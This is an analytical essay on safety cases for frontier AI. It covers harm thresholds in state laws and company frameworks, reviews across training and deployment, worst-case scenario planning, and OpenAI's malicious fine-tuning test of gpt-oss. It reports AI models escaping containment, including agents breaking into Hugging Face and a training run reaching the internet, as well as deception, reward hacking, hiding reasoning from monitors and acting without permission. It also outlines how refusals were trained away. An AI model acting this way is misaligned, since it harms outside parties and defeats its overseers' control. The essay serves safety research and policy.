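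The number of victims is easier to apply but harder to justify. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at more than 100 people, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, and New York's first version had a similar number. Both states then halved it, although no model had become more dangerous, and kept the $1 billion figure. A threshold of $1 billion or 50 victims equates each victim with $20 million in losses. On the low readings used above, OpenAI's figures equate each victim with $100 million, so OpenAI gives financial loss less weight relative to victims than California does.

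The single-incident condition excludes harm that accumulates across separate incidents. Neither state defines "incident". If somebody releases an engineered virus that kills people in 20 countries over six months, that is presumably one incident. If copies of one agent attack 100 hospitals in a week, it is less clear whether that is one incident or 100, and a developer would have an interest in counting 100.

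Whether a harm counts also depends on how the model contributed to it. California's weapons condition covers a model that helps people, but its cyberattack condition covers only a model that acts without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal gang uses the chat model to write an attack, checks every step, and destroys $2 billion worth of data. The loss is twice the threshold, but it seems to fall outside the definition because the gang supervised the work. If the gang had used the model to make nerve gas, the definition would apply. Anthropic's draft has no oversight condition for cyberattacks, at least as the press has described it, but the only weapons it covers are biological, so it would not cover the nerve gas.

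Both states also exclude information that is available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This limits the assessment to marginal risk, the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline. OpenAI's "net new" criterion has a similar effect, with the tools of 2021 as its baseline.

Because the threshold covers foreseeable risks, a developer has to consider what its model could do before anyone is hurt. The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft is a harder standard to meet. If a model could help to make a biological weapon but nobody seemed close to trying, the risk would be foreseeable but arguably not imminent. Neither state attaches a probability to "material", so the developer still has to decide how likely a risk must be to count as material.

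No test can show directly that a model would kill more than 50 people. Developers therefore use the harm threshold to decide which abilities to watch, and then set a capability threshold for each, which a model can cross without having caused any harm. SB 53 leaves the capability thresholds to the companies. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it can give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats, beyond what they could do with 2021 tools. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing the model. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's policies also rely on capability thresholds.

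### Three cases

Suppose an agent built on the chat model breaks into a retailer's network without anyone telling it to, and the breach costs the retailer $200 million. The breach meets the cause and single-incident requirements in California's definition, but the loss is a fifth of the $1 billion minimum. The definition would still apply to the model if a $1 billion breach of the same kind were foreseeable, and after the smaller breach the developer would find it hard to argue that it wasn't. Under Anthropic's draft, which has the same minimum, the government would also have to show that a larger breach was imminent.

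The retailer's loss is at most a thousandth of what OpenAI calls severe harm. However, a model that can attack reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish without help reaches OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity, however small the loss. The EU Code requires the developer to assess cyber offence in any case, so a small loss would not justify leaving out the ability behind the breach.

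Next, suppose the model commits 10,000 separate frauds, each taking $2,000 from a different person. The total is $20 million, a small fraction of the $1 billion minimum. At $150,000 each, the total would be $1.5 billion, but the frauds would still be 10,000 incidents. California's list includes theft by false pretence if the model acts without oversight, so only the single-incident condition would exclude this loss. However, a prosecutor might argue that one agent running one campaign is one incident, and the text does not rule that out.

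The EU definition suits this case better because it refers to a model's reach, which turns many small frauds into a large problem. But fraud is not one of the four specified risks, except perhaps when it involves large-scale manipulation. The developer would have to identify it as an additional risk and judge its impact on the market to be significant.

Finally, suppose 60 people kill themselves over a year after the chat model has encouraged them to. That exceeds the 50 deaths in both state laws and in Anthropic's draft, but each death is a separate incident. The causes don't fit either, since the model didn't make a weapon, attack a computer or escape anyone's control, and encouraging suicide does not normally count as murder. The threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is thousands of deaths, and the framework has no category for deaths like these.

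Under the EU Code, a developer could hardly overlook public health, because the legal definition includes it. But the developer might argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, since a much weaker chatbot can also encourage someone to die. The definition can be read that way, though this would be a strange reason to leave 60 deaths out of a safety case.

Developers would not have to report these deaths to the state either. Both states require developers to report "critical safety incidents", some of which have a much lower threshold. One injury is enough if it results from a loss of control or from theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The 60 suicides involve neither, because the model that caused them was working normally.

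### The objection that thresholds are arbitrary

Feakins and colleagues object that the same defect seems to become a hazard only above an arbitrary damage figure, and their objection also applies to these laws and policies. Suppose a training error makes the model ignore instructions to stop. SB 53 requires the developer to assess the risk if the worst foreseeable result is a loss of $1.1 billion, but not if it is $900 million, even though the engineers would find the same error and fix it the same way in both cases.

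Supporters of thresholds can reply that a threshold sets priorities for scrutiny and does not define harm, and the texts mostly support them. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk without implying that smaller risks are not risks. OpenAI states that its other safety work deals with many harms below its threshold, and that it set the bar high so that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". The capacity for scrutiny is also limited. Anthropic admits that there is not yet a mature group of independent evaluators, and those who exist cannot investigate every way a general-purpose model might hurt someone. New York's act leaves all other legal duties in place, so a company that causes a small harm can still be sued or prosecuted.

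This is a good reply to the complaint about the number. Any limit on effort has to fall somewhere, and a threshold of 50 deaths is no more arbitrary than a speed limit. But the reply is a weaker defense of the single-incident condition. If the purpose is to direct attention to the largest harms, 60 deaths in a year should rank above 51 in a day. OpenAI's fifth criterion suggests a different reason for the condition. When harm builds up slowly, a developer can notice the first deaths and change the model. After the release of an engineered virus, it may be too late to do anything. So it makes sense to require proof in advance for sudden or irreversible harms and to rely more on monitoring for gradual ones. This only works if somebody is monitoring and the developer has to act on the findings.

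Rationing has another drawback, because small harms are often the first sign of the defect that causes large ones. The $200 million breach is probably better evidence about the risk of a billion-dollar breach than any laboratory test. A developer that dismisses it as "below threshold" loses that evidence. Feakins and colleagues are partly right, because the threshold should apply when engineers decide how much work to put into a hazard they have already identified. A safety case can then use any of the figures in the table, as long as it still records the hazard.

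### Jobs and the economy

None of the American definitions mentions job loss. Both state laws count damage to property, but a lost salary isn't property damage in the ordinary sense, and layoffs spread over many employers wouldn't meet the single-incident condition either. Replacing staff with the chat model also meets none of the three causal conditions, because the model is doing what its user wants.

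OpenAI's phrase "economic damage" is broader than property damage, and mass unemployment could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But the *Preparedness Framework* has no labour category among its tracked or research areas. A gradual loss of jobs would probably also fail the criterion that harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, because governments can retrain people or pay them benefits, although a sudden collapse in one occupation might meet it.

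The four risks that the EU Code specifies do not include job loss either. The Code also has a procedure for identifying other systemic risks. A developer could use it to identify severe disruption of employment, because the legal definition of systemic risk refers to the EU market and to fundamental rights. The developer would have to make that judgement itself, and it has a commercial reason not to.

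Anthropic covers preparing workers for AI and sharing its financial benefits in a separate document, the *Economic Policy Framework*. Its list of catastrophic risks includes "automated research and development" because this could accelerate the other risks, not because researchers might lose their jobs. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the *Economic Policy Framework* and the *Advanced AI Framework* as two sides of the same challenge, but only the *Advanced AI Framework* would let a government block a release.

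## Which stages of a system's life the case covers

A safety case can support the single decision to release a model, or it can start with the design and continue through training, internal use and release until the developer retires the model. The scope matters because blocking a release can prevent only the harm that the model would do afterwards. By then, the developer has already trained and tested the model, and has usually let its own staff use it.

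A safety case that covers only release is easier to write. At that point the model has stopped changing for now, engineers can test it, and someone has to decide whether to release it. Most of the people who might get a wrong dose from the chat model won't use it before then. At the design stage there is no model to test, so the argument has to rest on forecasts and on the precautions around the model. But some harms can happen before release, and some faults are expensive to fix by then.

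### Design decisions and final tests

Feakins and colleagues base their criticism of release-only cases partly on a 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues, who focused on deployment decisions and said others could adapt their framework to decisions about continuing training. In a release-only case, the model counts as safe because the developer looked for faults and found none.

Aviation works differently, according to Feakins and colleagues. Engineers argue that an aircraft is safe because the decisions they made throughout development reduced the chance of injury. Tests, such as checking what a bird strike does to a propeller, are only one step in that argument. An AI developer could likewise change its training methods to limit what a model learns about chemical or biological weapons. Its managers could also decide, before building anything, whether to accept a design that performs better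 but makes the model's written reasoning harder for people to follow.

Suppose the developer of the chat model removes dangerous biology from the training data, and the finished model then does badly on a biology test. The developer has two reasons to think the model lacks dangerous abilities in biology. If the test turns out to be faulty, the removal of the training data is still a reason to think so.

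The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because aircraft engineers know fairly well how a part will behave when they choose it, whereas AI developers choose data and rewards and then have to find out what the model learned from them. Good training decisions are therefore weaker evidence of safety than good aircraft design decisions, so the safety case has to rely more on tests.

Buhl and colleagues have a partial answer to the criticism. They used deployment as their "primary example" but said that safety cases could also inform development decisions, such as whether to begin a training run. They also noted that developers in some industries write the case before they build the system and keep updating it. Still, none of the evidence in their sketch concerns decisions made during training, and other researchers are likely to copy a worked example more closely than a remark about its limits.

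The sketch doesn't need such evidence because it uses an inability argument. If a model can't help anyone make a weapon, how it got that way hardly matters. The history matters much more when the developer argues that a model could cause harm but won't. A model that earned rewards for cheating in training might behave well in the final tests because it recognises them as tests. In their list of open problems for AI safety cases, Hilton and colleagues asked how far current training encourages deception. Feakins and colleagues agree that the question belongs in a safety case, but they object to the suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They think the need for a careful organisation may grow with the model's abilities.

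### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the break-in as an unreleased model gaining access to outside systems during internal testing. A safety case that began at release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, which was not a customer for the model.

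OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development, as well as before release, for any model at "Critical", the level above "High", whatever the company planned to do with it. But OpenAI decided only on 7 August, weeks after the break-in, that its forthcoming model Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A rule like this protects outsiders during training only if the developer recognises a dangerous ability before the model has a chance to use it.

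OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for its results. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour "throughout all of training". Previously, its monitoring focused on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, and did not cover every training run or other job in which a model used tools.

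These precautions require more computation and delay work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computation needed to run the models it covers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that many Astra jobs were still on hold while engineers upgraded the environments they ran in. A company that expects these burdens before it has earned anything from a model has a reason to prefer a safety case that starts at release.

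A second failure followed on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited internet access despite OpenAI's attempts to isolate it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and said the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard to match because new complexity emerges at each level of AI ability. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a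 model acts against its developer's intentions.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical measures. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task as intended. They should also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its intentions from people who monitor that reasoning. To check containment, developers should use copies of the model from partway through training to attack the sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to hold it. A live monitor should be able to alert staff and pause the run automatically.

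The other two parts concern the organisation. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, they include:

- a record of dissenting views before the run
- approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist
- the ability to pause a run or return to an earlier version of the model
- an account of the remaining risk
- a search for the root cause of each incident, followed by public disclosure

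This is closer to what Feakins and colleagues want, because much of it concerns how engineers build the model. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal and external deployment or pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Feakins and colleagues criticise Hilton and colleagues for proposing a separate safety case for pre-training, since decisions at one stage affect the others. The same criticism applies to the guidelines. If a model learns to fool its grader during training, it may later tell a customer that it has finished a job when it hasn't, so whoever writes the release case needs to know what happened in training.

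Following these guidelines is also not the same as having a safety case because, as with a safety framework, compliance alone doesn't show that the system is safe enough. A developer could follow all of them without saying how likely a run is to damage somebody else's computers, or what likelihood would be acceptable. OpenAI presents the guidelines only as parts of a future safety case, so this is more a description of the remaining work than a refutation.

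thezvi calls the guidelines a good list to aim for but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt to cause harm as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt shows what the model will try as well as showing that the sandbox held. A developer that recorded only successful escapes would learn about its sandboxes and miss much of the evidence about the model.

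By November, OpenAI was using the term for something already in use. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that researchers there must link every job that runs an AI agent to an approved safety case. OpenAI had described full safety cases as an aspiration only six weeks earlier, so the approved documents are probably closer to its initial guidelines than to a safety case for a nuclear plant.

### Reviews between stages

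OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the approach beyond training. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

The protections change as a model moves from research to internal use. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model, so it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the containment. Once employees use the model in their work, they may give it access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, as IT之家 notes. Sandboxing then offers less protection, and OpenAI relies more on alignment, meaning the model's tendency to act as its developer intends, and on controls built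 into the surrounding system.

So the developer can't use the same argument at every stage. During research, the developer argues that the surroundings would contain the model even if it misbehaved. At release, the argument has to focus much more on how the model will behave among people the developer doesn't control. The record of what the model tried to do inside a sandbox may be strong evidence about that behavior, but the fact that the sandbox held for six months is little evidence of it.

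OpenAI's scheme sensibly places reviews at the points where exposure increases, but it starts later than the concept stage, where defence engineers begin. The company also runs the reviews itself. An internal group that advises its leaders may examine the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that outside assessors have begun to study training and internal use.

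### What the law requires before release

European law appears to leave most of this period to the developer. Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that the EU's AI Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a model reaches the market. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents, but an incident in a controlled test environment may fall outside those duties. The July break-in started in a test and harmed another company, so a test can't be assumed safe for outsiders just because it runs inside the developer's own systems.

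The Act still has some influence over training, because a developer that plans to sell a model in Europe will need evidence about the model's risks, and some of that evidence is available only during training. The Act has much less influence over a model that the developer keeps for its own research.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. But the act doesn't define "internal use", so it is unclear whether a training run or a test counts. The act's high threshold for catastrophic risk also applies to internal use.

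OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), covers models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only "in some cases", in connection with risks from models that get around oversight.

On Huijts's reading, neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires a developer to convince anyone that a training run is safe before starting it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed a requirement closer to this. Companies would have to prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of ability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal leaves open who would enforce this and what part governments would play.

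### When a safety case expires

A developer with a good case for release still has to decide how long the case holds. Feakins and colleagues reject the idea, which they attribute to a paper by Bowen and colleagues, that testing can stop once there is one convincing case. Safety engineers call a case that nobody looks at again "shelf-ware". The chat model's case could become outdated in several ways.

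| Change | Example with the chat model | What the developer must check again |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompting | Users share a prompt that draws out fuller answers about toxins | Whether the model is still below the red lines |
| New tools | The model can now run code and send email | What harm it can do by acting as well as by answering |
| Further training | An update makes it better at chemistry | Its abilities and its behaviour |
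| Wider access | The developer publishes the weights | Who can misuse it, and which safeguards still work |

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes buffers against the first three changes. The one-year buffer covers prompting and scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and guides it through longer tasks. The buffer for further training is just over 10 per cent of the computation used in pre-training, or roughly 10²⁵ operations for the imaginary model.

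Suppose the red line on a biology test is 50 points, the model scores 30, and the developer expects better prompts and tools to add 15 points within a year. The forecast score is 45, so the model passes. If the expected gain were 25 points, the model would fail today even though its current score is 20 points below the line. If users achieved the full 15-point gain in three months, the case would expire then, because the buffer is 15 points of improvement and the year is only a forecast of how long it will last. The developer therefore has to keep repeating the test with the best prompts and tools available.

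A buffer measured in computation suits an inability argument, since more training usually brings more ability. It is less suitable for an argument that depends on the model's behaviour, because a little training can change behaviour a lot. A newer version can also be worse than the one before. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it proved more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to act without the user's permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. A safety case for the older model would not have revealed these faults.

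Perplexity, the measure that OpenAI favours for its proposed limits, has a related problem. It measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and OpenAI would combine it with other tests. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reports. If a safety case expired only when perplexity reached a set value, users could make the model much more capable without triggering a new case.

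A buffer can't cover wider access, because wider access changes the setting for which the developer made the argument. A case for use by 500 employees provides little evidence about use by millions of strangers, so the developer needs a new case before it widens access. It should also reopen the case when people find a fault that pre-release tests missed.

The last stage is retirement. A developer that runs the chat model on its own servers can switch it off, but it still has to protect or delete the stored weights and warn anyone who depends on the model first. If it has published the weights, it can't withdraw other people's copies, so it would have to make its case for publication knowing that it couldn't end the model's use if the case turned out to be wrong.

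## Worst-case, credible and likely scenarios

If a developer publishes its model's weights, its safety case must cover whatever people later do with them. People disagree about whether the developer should plan for the worst possible outcome or the most frequent harms. "Worst case" can also mean several things, and the evidence the developer needs depends on which meaning it has to address.

### Five kinds of scenario

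Someone can describe the worst imaginable outcome without explaining how it would happen, so no test result can count against it.

A credible worst case is the most severe outcome for which someone can give a plausible causal path. Critics can then examine the path step by step. These paths are hard to find when the model is general-purpose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

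In nuclear engineering, a "design-basis accident" is one that a plant's design has to cope with. The entry *design basis accident* (2014) in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines it as conditions for which engineers design the plant using established criteria, and in which fuel damage and radioactive releases stay within authorised limits. The entry *design basis accident* in Sõnaveeb, an Estonian dictionary site, adds that engineers must use "conservative methodology", which in practice means choosing unfavourable assumptions where they are unsure.

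Natural events can exceed a plant's design basis, as the 2011 tsunami did at Fukushima, although some critics say that the plant's design basis for tsunamis was wrong in the first place, according to the Wikipedia article *Design-basis event*. Training slides on the International Atomic Energy Agency's design standard, *SSR 2/1 (Rev. 1)* (2024), stress margins against "cliff edge effects", where a slightly worse event has far worse results. The equipment that forms the last barrier to a large radioactive release needs a margin even for hazards beyond the design basis.

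British civil servants plan for emergencies with a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) adds that the scenario must be "challenging yet plausible" and rest on appropriate background information. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) notes that it is not a forecast of the most likely outcome. Civil servants choose the scenario first and then estimate its impact and likelihood, over five years for most risks and two years for malicious ones. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, they assume that up to half the population falls ill and give this scenario a 5 to 25 per cent chance.

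The term "expected case" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In ordinary speech it means the most likely outcome, while in statistics it means the average of all outcomes, weighted by their probability. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people and otherwise kills no one, the most likely number of deaths is zero and the expected number is ten.

Here is how the scenarios might look if the developer of the chat model worried about cyberattacks on hospitals.

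| Scenario | Example | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst imaginable | Every computer on Earth fails permanently | Nobody could test it |
| Credible worst case | Criminals use the model to find a flaw in software that 50 hospitals share, and lock their records | A developer deciding which paths to analyse |
| Design-basis accident | A skilled criminal spends a month trying to get past the safeguards | Engineers deciding what the safeguards must withstand |
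| Reasonable worst case | Thirty hospitals lose their computers for two weeks, with an estimated chance over two years | Emergency planners |
| Expected case | No attack in most years, but on average one hospital affected every three years | Anyone comparing this risk with others |

The design-basis row is only an analogy, since no authority has defined a standard attacker for frontier AI. A developer that chooses its own could choose a weak one. It can partly guard against this, as nuclear engineers do, by also testing against an attacker somewhat stronger than the one it designed for.

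### Three demands in one phrase

Suppose a reviewer tells the developer that its safety case "must deal with the worst case", meaning the attack on 50 hospitals. The reviewer could be asking for proof that the attack will happen, proof that it cannot happen, or an argument that the risk is acceptable even under pessimistic assumptions.

A safety case should not require proof that an accident will happen. An engineer can identify a hazard without predicting an accident. Such proof would also be impossible for most of the events that worry people, since an event with a 1 per cent chance probably won't happen. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "risk case", but even that would only have to show that the danger is too high.

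A developer can prove some narrow claims about preventing harm. For example, a model with no network connection cannot attack a hospital over the network, as long as the isolation holds. But to prove prevention for a model on general release, the developer would have to rule out every method that any user might find. Clymer and colleagues describe inability arguments, in which a red team lists ways to cause a catastrophe and tests whether the model can carry out tasks that stand in for them. The developer must then show that its red team is about as good as real attackers at finding these methods. Clymer and colleagues admit that this could be difficult, because the team is unlikely to think of everything.

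A safety case can meet the third demand. For arguments that rely on safeguards, Clymer and colleagues assume that some users and some models will try their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. The developer must then show that the safeguards would stop them. The developer doesn't need to know how many criminals want to attack hospitals, because the argument already assumes that at least one will try.

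If the estimated risk is acceptable under worst-case assumptions, the actual risk should be lower still, provided those assumptions really are pessimistic. If the estimate is unacceptable, the model may be dangerous or the assumptions may be too pessimistic. When an estimate multiplies five independent probabilities, each set ten times too high, the result is 100,000 times too high. A developer should therefore state each assumption separately, so that a reviewer can see which of them determines the result.

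### Planning for the worst

One of the three main reasons people give for concentrating safety cases on worst cases is that some harms are irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published in August, because it could stop offering the model but could not delete the copies people had downloaded. When the paper was written, people were downloading the model more than three million times a month.

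Another reason is that a large enough disaster leaves no chance to learn from it. After the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, other oil companies could use the inquiry's findings. If an accident destroyed a society's ability to recover, that society could not try again with better regulation.

The third reason is that losses may be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare events account for most of the total. For example, a hazard might kill ten people in a normal year and a million in one year in a thousand. Its long-run average would be about 1,010 deaths a year. But someone who watched it for 50 years would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing only normal years. They would then put the average at ten, about a hundredth of the true figure, even if they counted every death accurately.

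Worst-case arguments are hard to check for the same reasons. There will be little data on an event that must never be allowed to happen, and a causal path can look plausible because each step is easy to picture. Experts may agree about the path because they have all read the same few papers. Developers can get some evidence from near misses and from tests of single steps. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, killed no one but showed what OpenAI's agents would do outside a test environment. But even when most steps in a path are well tested, another step can still be a guess.

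Developers also have some choice over when a release becomes irreversible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Z.AI, a Chinese developer that helped to write the framework, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then more people gained access through Z.AI's servers, and finally the company published the weights. Z.AI could change its mind at any point before that last stage. Staging gives a developer time to learn from small failures, though it doesn't help with a danger that appears only after publication.

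### Starting with likely harms

The first argument for focusing on likely harms is that claims about them can be tested. For example, the developer can ask pharmacists to check 100,000 of the chat model's answers about medicines for wrong doses, then report the error rate. If the developer claims that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, another team can repeat the work and could disprove a false claim within weeks. Nobody could disprove a claim about an event expected once in a million years that quickly.

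These harms are also hurting people now. When a user takes a wrong dose, the developer can prevent the next case by fixing the model. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list bias, privacy violations and economic harms among the subjects that people in AI safety often treat as marginal. A developer that neglects known victims to study possible ones should at least be able to explain why.

But a record of past harm covers only what has already happened, so the heavy-tailed hazard above would look safe for decades. The record may also come from an older version of the model that couldn't do everything the new one can. A developer could write a safety case full of true, well-tested claims about wrong doses, but if it left out the hazard that accounts for most of the expected deaths, those claims would not show that the model is safe enough.

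Neither side's objection justifies ignoring the other kind of harm. A developer can measure frequent harms directly and use pessimistic assumptions for severe ones. People still disagree about how to divide limited time and money between the two, and they often use expected losses to decide.

### Two hazards with the same expected loss

Suppose one hazard has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people, and another has a 50 per cent chance each year of killing 20. Multiplying probability by deaths gives ten expected deaths a year for each.

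Over a century, the frequent hazard would strike about 50 times and kill about 1,000 people. The rare hazard has a 1 per cent chance of killing 100,000 or more in that time, and would otherwise kill nobody. Whether a society should treat the two as equally bad depends partly on the limits it sets for tolerable risk, and the average number of deaths does not determine those limits.

The larger practical problem is that the developer doesn't know the small probability very well. A tenfold error changes the ranking.

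| Hazard | Yearly probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Rare, as estimated | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Rare, if the true chance is ten times higher | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Rare, if the true chance is ten times lower | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |

If the rare hazard's true probability is higher, it deserves ten times as much attention as the frequent one, and if it is lower, a tenth as much. The frequent hazard's probability cannot be underestimated by that much, because it can at most double.

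A developer can correct its estimate for the frequent hazard from experience much faster than its estimate for the rare one. If the frequent hazard has a 50 per cent chance of occurring each year, ten years without an event would happen only about once in a thousand times, so a quiet decade would show that the estimate was probably too high. For the rare hazard, the chance of a quiet decade is 99 per cent if the true annual probability is 1 in 1,000 and 99.99 per cent if it is 1 in 100,000, so the developer would learn almost nothing from one about which figure is right.

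Overestimates and underestimates of a hazard's probability by the same factor do not cancel out. Suppose a hazard would kill 100,000 people, and the developer thinks its probability is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The expected loss is the average of 100 deaths and one death, which is 50.5, or about five times the loss from the middle estimate of 1 in 10,000. Someone who wants safety cases to cover the worst case can therefore fairly argue that ignorance about a severe hazard is a reason for more concern, but this reasoning has no obvious stopping point.

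### When severity has no limit

Suppose an advocate claims that a model has a one-in-a-trillion chance each year of causing human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, that is 0.008 expected deaths a year, far below the ten from the frequent hazard. The advocate then adds the 10¹⁶ people who might otherwise live in the future, which raises the expected loss to 10,000 lives a year. If a sceptic cuts the probability by a factor of a thousand, the advocate can restore the total by assuming a longer future with a thousand times as many lives.

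If severity has no upper limit, a severe enough outcome can outweigh any probability above zero, and evidence about the probability stops mattering. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging. The same reasoning can also support releasing the model, because someone can claim a one-in-a-trillion chance that it will prevent extinction. The decision then depends on two probabilities that nobody can estimate.

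One response is to count only people who are alive now. This prevents the expected number of deaths from growing without limit. But a yearly chance of one in 800 million that everyone dies still gives ten expected deaths a year, and no test of a model could distinguish that chance from one a hundred times smaller.

A better response is to require a credible causal path, with evidence for its steps, before including an estimate in the comparison. The British planners do something similar when they leave out highly unlikely extremes. A planner may still leave out something that later happens, so the nuclear margins beyond the design basis are useful. A developer could likewise list the severe scenarios it has not analysed, give its reasons, and review the list when the model gains new abilities.

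The objection about unbounded severity is therefore much weaker against a credible worst case than against the worst imaginable outcome. Someone with evidence for a 2 per cent chance of losing control of AI is not multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number. Critics may dispute the 2 per cent, but they have to examine the evidence to do so.

### OpenAI's test of an open-weight model

OpenAI carried out the best-documented worst-case test of this kind before it released gpt-oss. Most developers had judged open-weight models by how often the published version refused dangerous requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that an attacker could train the refusals away, so OpenAI tested its model by attacking it.

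The team imagined an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. It made one version that would no longer refuse requests, then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The paper calls this malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI did not release the altered models.

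The first step was easy. Further training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while keeping the model's general abilities. The results in the two fields were rather different:

- In biology, the altered model improved a lot on many tests, partly because it no longer refused. It answered written questions well but fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.
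- In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The model did slightly better on professional-level hacking puzzles, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where it had to carry out a whole operation, it succeeded in none without hints.

The team compared these results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" capability threshold in both fields. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the two scored about the same on average. In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss beat o3.

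OpenAI also compared the altered model with open-weight models already available, to estimate the marginal risk of a release. The altered model was generally the most capable in biology, but on most tests another open model came close to the unaltered gpt-oss. The team hadn't given the rival models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably exaggerated the altered model's lead. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk without greatly advancing what open models could do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and decided that even the altered model did not reach High in either field.

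This is stronger evidence than a refusal rate, but the team may not have found the true worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, and that a different kind of training might have added more knowledge. A test like this can only show the most that one team managed to get from the weights, so Tse and colleagues seem too generous in describing such tests as giving tighter upper bounds on what an attacker could get. OpenAI also judged its own model against a threshold it had set.

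The result can't be assumed to hold for newer models. A year later, OpenAI thought that Astra might have reached the higher Critical level in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued. They also warned against looking only at marginal risk. If ten successive releases each add three points to the best open-weight score on a test, each increase looks small, but together they add 30 points.

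Other developers seem to have been slow to follow. In a survey that draws mostly on work up to 2025, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. They also say that researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning and know less about other ways to alter a model, such as removing parts of it or merging it with another.

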